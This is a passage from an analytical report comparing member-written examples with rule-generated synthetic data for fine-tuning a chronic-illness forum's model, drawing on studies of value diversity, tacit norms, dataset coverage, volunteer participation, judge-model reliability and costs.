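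Using a judge from another company should reduce the bias toward a model's own text, but it may not bring in a different point of view, because models from different developers resemble one another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The people chose among four replies to everyday requests. Two replies expressed opposite values, one was balanced and one was a model's default answer. The main value scales ran from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. The models wrote their own replies to the same requests, and GPT-4o placed those replies on the same scales.

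People within each country differed widely, but the models' answers in English almost all fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that included only 41 percent of people's preferences. The exact figure is uncertain because GPT-4o's judgements matched the researchers' labels only 80 to 91 percent of the time. Errors of that size are still unlikely to explain why all 21 models cluster together.

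This matters when members choose between generated drafts. In an example from the paper, someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If every draft is secular, nobody can choose a religious reply, and the model cannot learn that anyone wanted one. On average, 15 percent of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one. When Zhang and colleagues instead prompted a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 percent. Training on these sets taught models a range of values better than training on answers sampled from all 21 models. The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

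The study concerns national populations and very broad values, despite the dataset's name. But it shows that models can write the rarer kind of answer when prompted to. So where a forum knows what is missing, it can ask for variety or write a rule against the usual answer.

### Why tacit norms never enter the pipeline

The regulars ask before they advise, but none of the 12 rules mentions this habit, so it isn't in the generator's prompt and the judge doesn't score it. A reply that gives a tired newcomer five tips for better sleep without asking anything first can get full marks.

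The model still learns something about advice from the examples. Chat models usually respond to a problem with suggestions, so suppose that 1,200 of the 1,440 replies offer suggestions without first asking whether they are wanted. The model is then trained on 1,200 replies that break the forum's norm. Training on data that complies with all 12 rules can therefore move a model further from the forum's norms than it was before.

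Researchers can detect some tacit norms from how members react to one another. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, describe social norms as mostly unwritten and point out that earlier computational work on online communities focused on explicit rules. They studied 13 Reddit communities along six dimensions: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity. A language model rewrote comments to change only one dimension, for instance turning "ty!" into "thank you". Another model, trained on the votes real comments had received, predicted how well the community would like each version.

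Even closely related communities preferred different tones. The science forum r/askscience had a much stronger preference for very supportive comments than r/shittyaskscience, its mostly sarcastic spin-off, so a single default tone would suit at most one of them.

However, the method finds only norms that somebody has thought to measure. GPT-4 suggested the dimensions, and people who knew the communities helped to select them. A patients' forum could use the method to measure how much its members like sarcasm, but none of the six dimensions would show that regulars ask before giving advice.

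### What the trained model picks up

Generated text is a poorer substitute for human text when a task depends on judgement. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, trained classifiers for ten tasks on either real texts or texts written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They had 54 crowdworkers compare the tasks in pairs to rank them by subjectivity. The table gives scores out of 100 for one type of classifier on five of the tasks, ordered from least to most subjective.

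| Task | Real texts | Generated from instructions alone | Generated with real examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Spam messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Across the six most subjective tasks, classifiers trained on texts generated from instructions alone scored an average of 27 points lower than those trained on real texts. Across the other four, they scored between 5 and 6 points lower. Including real examples in the prompt reduced the larger gap to about 11 points, and for irony, classifiers trained on the generated texts did better than those trained on real ones. Li and colleagues suggest that ironic tweets are a loose, creative form that suits a language model. In most of the tasks, classifiers trained on generated text also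 did worse on the texts that people disagreed about.

A classifier only has to recognise humour, while the forum's model has to write it, so the numbers don't transfer, but the pattern probably does. The forum has a second disadvantage because patients use a lot of specialised vocabulary. The researchers suspect that this kind of vocabulary caused one of their worst results, which was for financial news.

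The narrowness of generated text also affects models that write. In a second experiment, Schaffelder and Gatt compared human answers to about 15,000 general questions with answers from 12 models. The generated answers were roughly three times as long and used a smaller vocabulary. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model chooses from at each point. The smaller Llama model's median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on answers from other models of its size and 7.0 on human answers.

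They then fine-tuned models on answers from one model, from several models or from people. Training on answers from several models predicted human text better than training on answers from one, so a forum that generates data should consider using more than one generator. The range of meanings was almost as wide in the generated answers as in the human ones (0.95 against 0.97), so most of the loss was in the wording. That loss is tolerable for general questions, but it would matter more on a forum where "Flares don't check your mood first" conveys as much as a paragraph.

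Asking the generator for more variety helps only up to a point. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested training sets at seven levels of diversity on two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing stories. More diverse sets generally produced better models, but models trained on the same amount of real data still did better. For stories, real data won even when the generated set was more diverse, probably because the generated stories differed from real ones in length and content. The models were scored by how well they predicted real texts. LIMA's training showed that this is a poor guide to whether an answer is good, but it is relevant to a forum that wants its model to sound like its members. A generator told to be more varied may invent unusual members, such as a lighthouse keeper with lupus, and still leave out the kind of people who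 really post, such as a newcomer whose sister blames her.

### How far real posts, newer models and corrections help

There is good evidence that a forum with a large archive could train a model on its posts to sound like its members. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets from each of six communities concerned with diet and body image. They compared the results with a version that was not fine-tuned but had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. The fine-tuned models' tweets were closer to the community's in meaning, emotional tone and toxicity, even after the researchers removed any that nearly copied a real one.

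It is much weaker evidence for generating data from rules, because people wrote the training text. Sounding like a community is also different from following its norms. One of the six communities promoted eating disorders, and the model trained on its text reproduced that outlook so closely that the model's answers to a screening questionnaire indicated a high risk. A patients' forum has no such purpose, but its archive contains the posts that led members to write the rule about attitude.

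*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on survey data can erase differences between cultures. It also cites a more favourable result from Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from social science experiments and brought the best model's predictions 26 percent closer to people's actual answers. That result needed far more human data than a forum has.

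Part of the criticism applies less to newer models, because much of the evidence on errors comes from GPT-3.5 and other models from 2023. A stronger model is more likely to identify "stress is the last thing your body needs" as a claim about illness. However, the caricatures in *When Synthetic Users Fail* came from newer Claude and Llama models. A stronger model also lacks whatever information the prompt leaves out, so even one that interpreted all 12 rules perfectly could not infer from them that regulars ask before they advise.

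Members can correct the rules as well as the replies. Adding "or that people are to blame for being ill" to a rule takes a minute once somebody sees the need. Reading generated replies can even reveal a tacit norm. If a newcomer only wanted to complain and the reply offers five sleep tips, a regular will probably object, and members can then add a thirteenth rule. But reading replies improves fidelity and does little for coverage. If none of the 120 replies deals with a husband who thinks his wife is lazy, members will find the gap only by comparing the generator's list of situations with last month's forum posts.

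## What do a few hundred examples leave out?

Three hundred examples will miss some situations that come up on a forum every month, and they will reflect the habits of the few members who wrote them. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many situations are missing. The model learns the habits of whoever volunteers, and the largest body of evidence on who volunteers comes from a project about languages rather than norms.

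### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose that a kind of situation makes up a share *p* of what people post, and that the forum picks *n* posts at random for its members to answer. Each pick misses that situation with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Share of posts | Chance that 300 examples include none | Chance that they include fewer than three | Examples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
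|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 6% | 149 |
| 1% | 5% | 42% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 81% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% | 2,995 |

On a forum with 100 new threads a week, a situation that makes up 0.5 percent of threads comes up about twice a month, so regulars would not think of it as rare. There may be many such situations. If there are 40, each with a 0.5 percent share, they make up a fifth of all threads, and 300 random examples would leave out about nine of them.

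A gap in the examples does harm where the forum's way of responding differs from the model's default, for instance when a member announces that they are stopping treatment. A gap may not matter when someone asks how to keep injections cold on a flight, because an ordinary chat model will probably give an answer that members find acceptable.

Members who write from memory will miss more situations than the formula predicts, because they don't choose them at random. They are likely to remember arguments and funerals better than somebody asking whether afternoons are the worst for everyone. If dull posts like that make up 2 percent of the forum but only one in 500 of the situations volunteers think of, the chance that 300 examples include none rises from 0.2 to 55 percent. Repetition has a similar effect. If volunteers write three versions of every idea, their 300 examples are equivalent to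 about 100 independent picks, and the chance of missing a situation that makes up 1 percent of the forum rises from 5 to 37 percent.

A grid helps with both problems. The forum lists 15 topics and five kinds of poster, such as newcomers and carers, and members write four examples for each of the 75 combinations. Bereavement then gets 20 examples. If only 0.5 percent of posts were about bereavement, a random sample of 300 would include one or two. The forum may want more than four examples per combination for its most common topics, because a set made up mostly of rare crises could make the model treat ordinary grumbling as a crisis.

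A topic that nobody lists gets no examples, so members should consult last month's posts when they list the topics. They can also ask other people what is missing.

### What group discussion brought out in STELA

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) put that question to people whom AI developers rarely consult. The Google DeepMind researchers recruited 44 people in the United States for eight online focus groups, two each for women and for Latina/o/x, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Experts on abusive speech suggested themes, a language model generated conversations with a chatbot about them, and the researchers selected ambiguous ones. Participants rated the chatbot's conduct on their own, discussed it with a moderator and then rated it again. In the first session for each group, the moderator also asked what the themes had left out, and the researchers used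 the answers to prepare the second.

In the discussions, participants gave reasons and context that a rating could not have recorded. In one conversation, the chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct" but pointed out that states don't provide the same services to black schools. In another, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that five years in industry made the engineer ineligible. A participant objected that such an answer could put somebody off higher education altogether.

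Two of the researchers turned comments like these into 38 rules and compared them with the rules that developers had written for the models Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. They labeled each rule with one or more of ten categories. Impartiality accounted for 21 percent of the labels on the participants' rules, 4 percent of those on Sparrow's and none of those on the other two sets. The participants' rules also emphasized admitting uncertainty and not making assumptions about the user more than the developers' rules did. Avoiding harm accounted for 11 percent of the labels on the participants' rules, compared with 30 to 73 percent on the developers' sets.

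The groups also differed. Consideration for the user's feelings and circumstances made up 19 percent of the labels on the women's rules and none of those on the Latina/o/x groups' rules. Only the Latina/o/x groups asked the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens". A forum that consulted only one kind of member could miss such norms without noticing.

The study cannot show how much of this came from discussion, because it compares the participants' rules with developers' rules, not with what the same people would have written alone. Participants also reacted to conversations the researchers had chosen, rather than proposing rules themselves. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that such a small sample must have left gaps. Their participants shared a demographic group, whereas a forum's regulars share years of conversation. Regulars might therefore come up with more specific norms, though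 they may also be slower to contradict a friend.

### A few authors can write most of the data

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a project organised by Cohere's research community that invited volunteers to write and edit fine-tuning examples in their own languages. Over about a year, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and the project published 204,114 examples in 65 languages. About 68 percent of the registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. Contributors were active on an average of five days, mostly soon after joining.

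The organisers set no quotas, and the number of examples varied widely by language, from 14,597 in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish. The median language had 15 contributors, but in 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi had one author each. A prolific author can also repeat a mistake many times. One person with 3,684 contributions in three languages misunderstood the format and used an extract from a text as the prompt and its continuation as the response.

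Many examples in the Aya dataset concern general knowledge, such as the capital of Bahia, and two competent authors would write much the same thing about it. Two members of a patients' forum could disagree about when to joke and how bluntly to correct a relative, so an imbalance in how many examples each author wrote would affect the forum's model more than a model trained on Aya.

The forum can measure the imbalance by calculating an effective number of authors:

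$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of the examples that member *i* wrote. If ten members write 30 each, *N* is 10. If two of them write 90 each and the other eight write 15 each, *N* is 5, the same as if five people had written equal shares. A limit of 30 examples per person would raise *N* to 9 but cut the total to 180, which would reduce coverage unless the forum found more writers. The forum could instead keep all 300 examples and have other members rewrite some of the prolific writers' replies.

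Rewards can change what volunteers write. Aya's organisers awarded points for contributions and showed them on a leaderboard. Halfway through the project, they added a quality score, with guidelines that encouraged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and the responses became noticeably longer. Longer responses suited the project's aims but would not suit a forum whose members write short replies.

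Some members will hardly write. Somebody in a flare has no energy for it, and a newcomer doesn't yet know how the regulars would answer. But newcomers know best how a reply feels to a newcomer, so the forum could ask them to judge replies instead. In *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) propose that any such project should ask early who might be left out and why, and state openly who is missing. Their paper sets out a framework for collecting recordings of queer speakers and does not test it, but a forum could follow the advice with very little effort.

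### What to do when members disagree

Suppose 60 percent of the volunteers tell people to rest through a flare and 40 percent tell them to keep moving gently. The forum can keep both kinds of reply, settle on one, or label the difference.

If it keeps both, training pushes the model towards giving each answer about as often as the examples do. Treat the reply as a single choice, and let *q* be the probability that the model recommends rest. The average training error is then

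$$L(q) = -0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *q* is 0.6. Two people who post the same message on the same day could therefore get opposite advice. Peter and Devlin describe this approach, in which each view appears as often as people hold it, as distributional pluralism. It may suit a simulation of public opinion better than a forum where someone acts on the reply. Peter and Devlin also note that preference training with a reward model tends to narrow a model's range of answers more than fine-tuning on examples does, so a later round of such training could remove the minority's answer after the forum had decided to keep it.

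A majority vote would make the model consistent but leave the views of 40 percent of the volunteers out of the data. A compromise, such as recommending rest in the morning and movement in the afternoon, could be worse, because nobody on the forum believes it. Peter and Devlin criticise both STELA and Collective Constitutional AI for merging people's views into a single set of principles, which leaves little room for conflicting views. As an alternative, they point to WikiBench, a system in which Wikipedia's editors label data together and record ambiguity that a single combined label would hide.

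A forum that has recorded its disagreements can use the labels in two ways. Members can write replies that present the main views together, such as "Half of us rest and half of us potter about. What has your body put up with before?" This is called Overton pluralism, after the range of opinions that a society considers reasonable. The engineer can also add a short label to each training prompt, such as "wants to rest" or "wants to keep active", so that the model learns to adapt its answers to the person's preference. Peter and Devlin call such a model steerable, and warn that fixed labels can reduce people to stereotypes.

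The choice should depend on what the disagreement is about. A difference in tone does no harm, and keeping both versions may stop the model from repeating itself. For practical questions with no agreed answer, a reply that presents both views is more honest than one chosen by vote. But members should remove replies that break a rule, unless they decide to change the rule. In the trading-charter experiment, the norm was undone when just 2 percent of the examples conflicted with it.

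### Giving input and having control

Members can write every example and still have little say over the model. An engineer might drop 60 of 300 examples for being too short, choose which saved version of the model to release and put it on the forum the same evening. Peter and Devlin describe projects such as STELA as consultative, because people give their views but cannot determine the final model. They also adopt the term "participation-washing" for schemes that look inclusive but use a community's cheap or free labour without giving it real influence.

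Control would require at least a vote on whether to release the model and a way to withdraw it later. A community can get this control more easily with an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Peter and Devlin discuss low-rank adaptation, a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small separate file. A community could own that file, license it to others and end the licence if it disliked how they used the model. After its project with Anthropic was tied to a closed model, the Collective Intelligence Project developed a framework that any group can use to shape an open one, which it describes in *Community Models*. Many communities would still need outside help with the training, as Peter and Devlin concede, so an engineer would keep some influence.

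Members may not want all this control. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) studied Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets on online abuse with people who have experienced it or work with victims. Tattle wanted its contributors to help govern the data. Most interviewees thought the project's leaders should decide how to deal with technology companies, and some, such as journalists who had faced physical violence, had more urgent worries. One returning contributor, however, questioned the licensing terms and argued for more independence. A forum should expect something similar, with perhaps one or two of its 20 writers willing to sit on a committee, and they may not be typical.

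### What the work asks of members

Tattle's largest task in the study was a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely to hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle held six 90-minute online workshops with 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists. Full attendance would have taken 207 hours of their time in total, about twice what the forum needs for 300 examples at 20 minutes each. But these figures don't show how fast members could write complete examples, because test prompts don't need model answers and Tattle's own team wrote some of the prompts from the discussions.

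Writing about painful subjects can harm the writer. Tattle held no more than one workshop a week, opened the documents only during sessions, had people work in groups and offered contributors counselling. The forum's volunteers will have to write about deaths, despair and being disbelieved by doctors, often from their own lives, and the grid makes this harder because it requires four examples of every painful combination. Members should be free to skip a topic without explaining why, even if that leaves a gap in the examples.

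Pay affects who takes part. Tattle paid everyone 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the usual rate for such work in India. An assistant professor told the researchers the money was a bonus but acknowledged that others might not see it that way. A past contributor declined to join because they expected higher pay. If the forum pays nothing, members with secure incomes and spare time are likely to write more of the examples, and the model will learn more of their habits.

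Consent is complicated because an example can reveal things about its writer. For the people Sheppard and colleagues write about, a recording labelled with the speaker's gender identity may disclose that the speaker is queer. On the forum, a reply that mentions three flares since March and an unhelpful brother might let a colleague recognise someone who has kept an illness secret. If the writer adapted the prompt from a real newcomer's post, it may expose the newcomer too. But organisers shouldn't assume that everyone wants secrecy. Sheppard and colleagues also describe StammerTalk, a project in which people who stutter recorded their own speech and pressed for its public release.

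Members should know before they start whether they can withdraw their examples. Deleting an example from the dataset does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. With only 300 examples, the engineer can train the original model again without the withdrawn ones, and could do this every few months. Withdrawal becomes much harder if the forum has published the dataset, or if a generator model has used the example as a pattern for hundreds of others.

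Ownership is unsettled even at Tattle, which has considered whether companies should pay for its data and whether contributors should receive royalties. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues mention licences, such as the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, that language communities have written to deter outsiders from taking data without giving anything back. Sheppard and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which matters need the group's agreement and which are personal. The forum's members could, for example, choose the licence together, while each writer decides whether to use a name and whether to withdraw.

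### Rules also come from the few who turn up

Most of these objections apply to rule-expanded data as well. A dozen members at a meeting may write the forum's 12 rules, and they are likely to be the same confident regulars who would have written the examples. In STELA, two researchers worded all 38 rules. A short list also leaves decisions to whoever applies it. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) argues that judging which response has the most good qualities, as one principle requires, can itself be a normative task and so shifts power away from the public. On the forum, the generator and judge models decide what counts as "imply". With a set of 300 examples, members can at least see who wrote the replies and ask the writers what they meant.

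Writing examples can also change what a group thinks its norms are. Contributors to Tattle's list of abusive terms noticed that some of the sexual insults also demeaned sex work as a profession, and proposed a new category for them. Those who worked on the Hindi prompts questioned the heading "sex-related crimes", which came from the organisation funding the work, and argued for "sexual violence". A volunteer who fills in a grid alone may discover less than these contributors, who were experienced and were discussing a subject they knew well.

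The forum could try this on a small scale before it writes the rest of its examples. Three regulars would answer the same 20 messages separately, then compare their replies. If all three ask whether advice is welcome, they have found a tacit norm, but if one never asks, they have found a disagreement to discuss. The exercise takes 20 hours of writing and produces 60 usable replies, but they cover only 20 situations, when replies to 60 different messages could have covered 60.

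## What do direct comparisons of human-written and generated data show?

No published study appears to have trained one model on examples written by a community's members and another on data generated from that community's rules, then asked members which model follows their norms better. The nearest comparisons concern factual questions, stereotypes and national cultures, and their results conflict. In some, adding about a hundred human-written examples helps more than adding thousands of generated ones, while in others generated data does better. The forum could run the missing comparison itself with about $500 worth of its members' time.

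### Replacing human data a little at a time

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the size of a training set fixed and replaced more and more of its human-written examples with generated ones. They used eight datasets, four for deciding whether a passage supports a claim and four for answering questions about a passage. They generated the examples with GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each mixture, and tested it on claims and questions from the original datasets.

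On almost all the datasets, performance hardly fell until about 90 percent of the examples were generated. Beyond that it dropped sharply. On CoQA, a set of questions from conversations about a text, the model scored 47.9 with human data only, 44.5 with 90 percent generated data and 18.2 with nothing else. (The score, out of 100, measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer.)

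Ashok and May then examined the last few percent more closely, using 5,000 examples for most datasets. The table shows scores on the question-answering datasets, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | 250 human examples in 5,000 | 125 human examples in 5,000 | No human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA (children's stories) | 38.8 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 37.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
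| CoQA (conversational questions) | 30.3 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 68.7 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

The first 125 human examples helped on every dataset, though only slightly on QAConv. The second 125 made little consistent difference. CoQA's scores varied so widely between runs that its apparent fall from 38.4 to 30.3 may be chance. The pattern also held with training sets of 3,000 examples. With 1,000 it was less stable, and in a minority of cases the human examples did not help. The forum's set of 1,440 generated replies is closer in size to the 1,000-example sets.

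The researchers also estimated how many generated examples it takes to match 200 human ones. They trained models on generated sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

Here *x* is the number of generated examples and *y* is the score. The researchers then added 200 human examples to a generated set, measured the new score *y*\*, and calculated how many generated examples alone would reach the same score, which is exp((*y*\* − *a*₀)/*a*₁). If *a*₁ is 2, for instance, a two-point gain is equivalent to multiplying the size of the generated set by 2.7, and a six-point gain is equivalent to multiplying it by 20.

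| Dataset | Median number of generated examples needed to match 200 human ones | Generated examples per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia entries) | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

The figure for FEVER is low because extra data of either kind soon stopped helping. The figure for FairyTaleQA is an extrapolation far beyond any dataset the researchers trained on, and they advise against taking it literally. They suggest that human data may sometimes produce performance that no amount of generated data would match.

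They get the price comparison backwards when they write that human annotation is more cost-effective on WANLI if a generated example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one. By the medians above, one human example is as useful as about 85 generated ones, so human annotation is more cost-effective as long as a human example costs less than about 85 times as much as a generated one. The figure of 73 also doesn't match the published medians.

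### Why norms may behave differently

The purely generated sets in these experiments had more human help than the forum's would. For each new example, the researchers gave the generator a human-written passage, which supplied the facts, and three examples from the human training data. They also specified whether the claim should be true or false. Without that instruction, about 90 percent of the generated claims were true, compared with 33 to 60 percent in the original datasets. A generator working from 12 rules would have no such passage, and perhaps nobody knows what proportion of the posts should need correcting.

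The human examples also had an advantage because they came from the same source as the test. People who write questions for a dataset share habits, and in these datasets they mostly asked about things near the start of the passage, a pattern a model can learn. When Ashok and May trained on some fact-checking datasets and tested on another, human data still did better, but only by 6 to 7 points of accuracy overall. Accuracy declined steadily as human examples were removed, with no sudden drop when the last ones were gone. A few human examples therefore seem to help most when they closely resemble the data the model will be used on.

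This could make members' examples especially valuable to the forum, which wants its model to pick up members' habits. But the benefit may be limited to the kinds of situation members wrote about. If nobody wrote an example about stopping treatment, a post about it may be more like the test on an unfamiliar dataset.

The form of the answers also explains part of the sharp fall. Generated answers were longer than human ones, so they matched short reference answers less closely. On a looser measure, which seems to count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, the CoQA score was 58.2 percent at both 90 and 100 percent generated data. On ROPES and QAConv that measure fell by around 10 points, so form was not the whole explanation. Learning only the expected length of an answer is a trivial gain for fact checking, but it would be useful for a forum whose regulars write short,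 dry answers.

Factual tasks also have checkable answers, and classifiers trained on generated text fell further behind those trained on human-written text when the task was subjective, such as humour, which is a reason to expect a larger gap on norms. However, *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) reports that models learned to recognise emotions in social media comments almost as well from a limited set of human comments supplemented with generated ones as from a full human set.

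For skills with checkable answers, generated data can beat human-curated data. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning on generated data produced much better models on every task than fine-tuning on the same amount of the original seed data. On one task, an arithmetic puzzle, generating only the answers to existing questions worked slightly better than generating both questions and answers, because some of the new questions were poor. Generated data probably did better overall because a strong model writes better solutions than the seed data contains. No generator has that advantage on the forum, where members decide what a good reply is.

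Schaffelder and Gatt come closest to isolating the effect of who wrote the replies, because their human and generated training answers responded to the same questions. They measured the original model's perplexity on the trained models' answers. For the smaller model, perplexity was 1.30 on its own answers, 1.26 after training on its own family's answers, 1.38 after training on answers from several models and 2.68 after training on human answers. Human answers moved the model much further from its usual way of writing. The forum's members want that change, but it may also make responses worse. In a test with harmful requests, training on human answers tended to lower response quality, while training on generated answers preserved it.

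### Text by a community and text about it

Another experiment compared two kinds of human writing and suggests that it matters whether a community wrote the text itself. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LGBTQ+ bias test that GPT-3.5 later failed to reproduce. The test has 45,540 sentence pairs based on a survey of 295 people. The ideal score is 50 out of 100, and a score above 50 means that a model associates the stereotypes more with LGBTQ+ people than with straight or cisgender people.

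The researchers fine-tuned 16 small models on about 4.1 million sentences from news articles on LGBTQ+ issues, and other copies on a similar amount of text from tweets. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 after training on news and to 49.5 after training on tweets. These are reductions of about 9.3 and 17.0 points, but the paper gives them as 10.28 and 17.98. The differences it lists for one model, OPT-350m, also do not match that model's scores.

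An average near 50 can hide models that overshot 50. Half of the tweet-trained models scored below 50, and one scored 36.7, meaning it attached the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. Each model's distance from 50, in either direction, is a fairer measure. That distance averaged 16.5 points before training, 9.2 after training on news and 7.5 after training on tweets. The tweet-trained copy was closer to 50 for 10 of the 16 models. The community's own text still did better, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

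The sources differed in other ways too. Felkner and colleagues found the tweets through campaign hashtags, so the people who wrote them were not a sample of the community, and some probably did not belong to it. Tweets are also closer to ordinary conversation than news reports are. Neither source was machine-written, and both were thousands of times larger than a set of a few hundred examples. The result is still relevant to a generator model that has learned about lupus mostly from doctors and charities, because that model would also be producing text about a community from outside it.

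### Two conflicting results on national cultures

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tested whether native speakers' judgements make models better at answering questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, including social norms and everyday common sense. Native speakers rated answers, most of them written by models, from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The best and worst answers to each question became a preference pair.

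Training on these pairs worked better than training on general-purpose preference data, some of it written by models and some translated from English. The Arabic set had 644 questions, about a third as many as the general sets, and the Japanese set had 757, about one seventeenth as many as the largest general set. The gains depended on the starting model. Gemma 2 9B's score on Chinese culture rose from 6.49 to 6.89 out of 10, while Mistral 7B's score, which started much lower, rose only from 3.53 to 3.61.

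The comparison does not show whether the human judgements were responsible for the result. Unlike most of the general data, the native speakers' data was about the three cultures, so generated data on the same cultural questions might have worked just as well.

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, report exactly that kind of result. They generated data for 15 cultures and found that as few as 200 examples could align a model with a culture better than larger datasets, including some that people had curated by hand. Their system has a model play several people from the culture and write candidate answers. It scores an answer *y* to a question *x* partly by how strongly the answer points to the culture *c*:

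$$\log p(c \mid x, y) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

If the model puts the probability that a question comes from a particular culture at 10 percent, and at 40 percent when also given the answer, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The system also favours answers that differ from those it generates for other cultures, then rewrites the questions to bring out such answers.

A forum could apply the same idea by discarding generated replies that could have come from any support group. But the method favours answers that a model rates as typical of a group, and models tend to caricature groups. A reply that crams in "flares", "a moan" and a rude joke would be easy to link to the forum but might make its members wince. Models' training data also contains a great deal about China and Japan, but may contain almost nothing from this forum. Yao and colleagues measured success on benchmarks, which are a weaker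 test than asking people from each culture to judge the answers.

### Can a judge model stand in for the members?

Most of the comparisons above relied on automatic scores, because asking people is slow. For norms, automatic scoring is useful only if a model can tell what a community likes. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 cases from 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, a model read a community profile, a post and about four possible replies, then tried to pick the reply the community preferred, as inferred from votes. The best model was right 40 percent of the time, and most were right 30 to 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Models did worse on communities with fewer subscribers.

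The models were much better at identifying a community than at predicting its preferences. GPT-4o picked the right community from a list 84 percent of the time but chose the preferred reply only 39 percent of the time. It identified communities almost as well without seeing any votes, so it was probably relying on subject and vocabulary. Similarly, a judge model might easily recognise that a reply belongs on a forum about long-term illness but fail to predict whether regulars would like it.

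Lin and Wei had three judge models compare replies written in a community's style and took the majority verdict. The verdicts closely matched those of human annotators, with 97 percent agreement on replies the annotators thought better. But the annotators were three paid people who knew general internet culture, and they were told to judge only by a profile that GPT-4o had written. High agreement therefore shows that the judges apply a profile much as outsiders do. If the profile leaves out the habit of asking before advising, the judges and the annotators will both miss it. Another reason to doubt the ratings is that the judges rated DeepSeek-R1 the best writer by a wide margin, yet it was among the worst at choosing the reply a community preferred.

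In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness and a partial remedy. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and asked models to tell comments in the top 5 percent by votes from those in the bottom 70 percent. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best prompted model scored 0.62, and asking models to reason step by step did not help. With simple prompts, models rejected over 80 percent of the comments that the communities valued. They undervalued inside references, casual humour and personal experience, among other things. The reply about the sister has two of these three features.

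Small models trained on each community's own votes reached 0.74, which still leaves many errors. Training them took up to about 4,000 labelled comments per community. The prompted models were given a short description of the community and at most three examples, so a judge with the forum's 12 rules and dozens of rated replies in its prompt might do better. Lin and Wei found that models predicted preferences more accurately when they were given real conversations instead of a summary.

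An unreliable judge is a particular problem in comparisons because its errors may favour one side. Suppose one model is trained on rule-expanded data and another on members' examples, and members would approve 80 percent of the replies from each. The second model's replies are shorter and blunter, and the judge is more lenient towards smooth, generated prose. It passes 95 percent of the good replies and 60 percent of the bad ones from the first model, but only 85 and 30 percent from the second. The first model then scores 88 percent and the second 74, a gap of 14 points, although members would approve both equally often. Collecting more cases would make the wrong answer look more certain. A single judge model scored SpecAlign's gains, most of which were smaller than this gap.

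### What each strategy would cost the forum

If the forum values members' time at $25 an hour, the 100 hours needed to write 300 examples cost $2,500. If members spend two minutes reading each of 1,440 generated replies and marking what is wrong, the review takes 48 hours and costs $1,200. Generating the replies adds about $55 at SpecAlign's prices.

These figures leave out some work for both methods. The community may first have to write its rules, and other members should also read the hand-written examples.

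| Work | 300 members' examples | 1,440 rule-expanded examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the rules (12 members, three one-hour meetings) | None | $900 |
| Writing or generating the examples | $2,500 | $55 |
| Review by members, two minutes each | $250 | $1,200 |
| Total | $2,750 | $2,155 |

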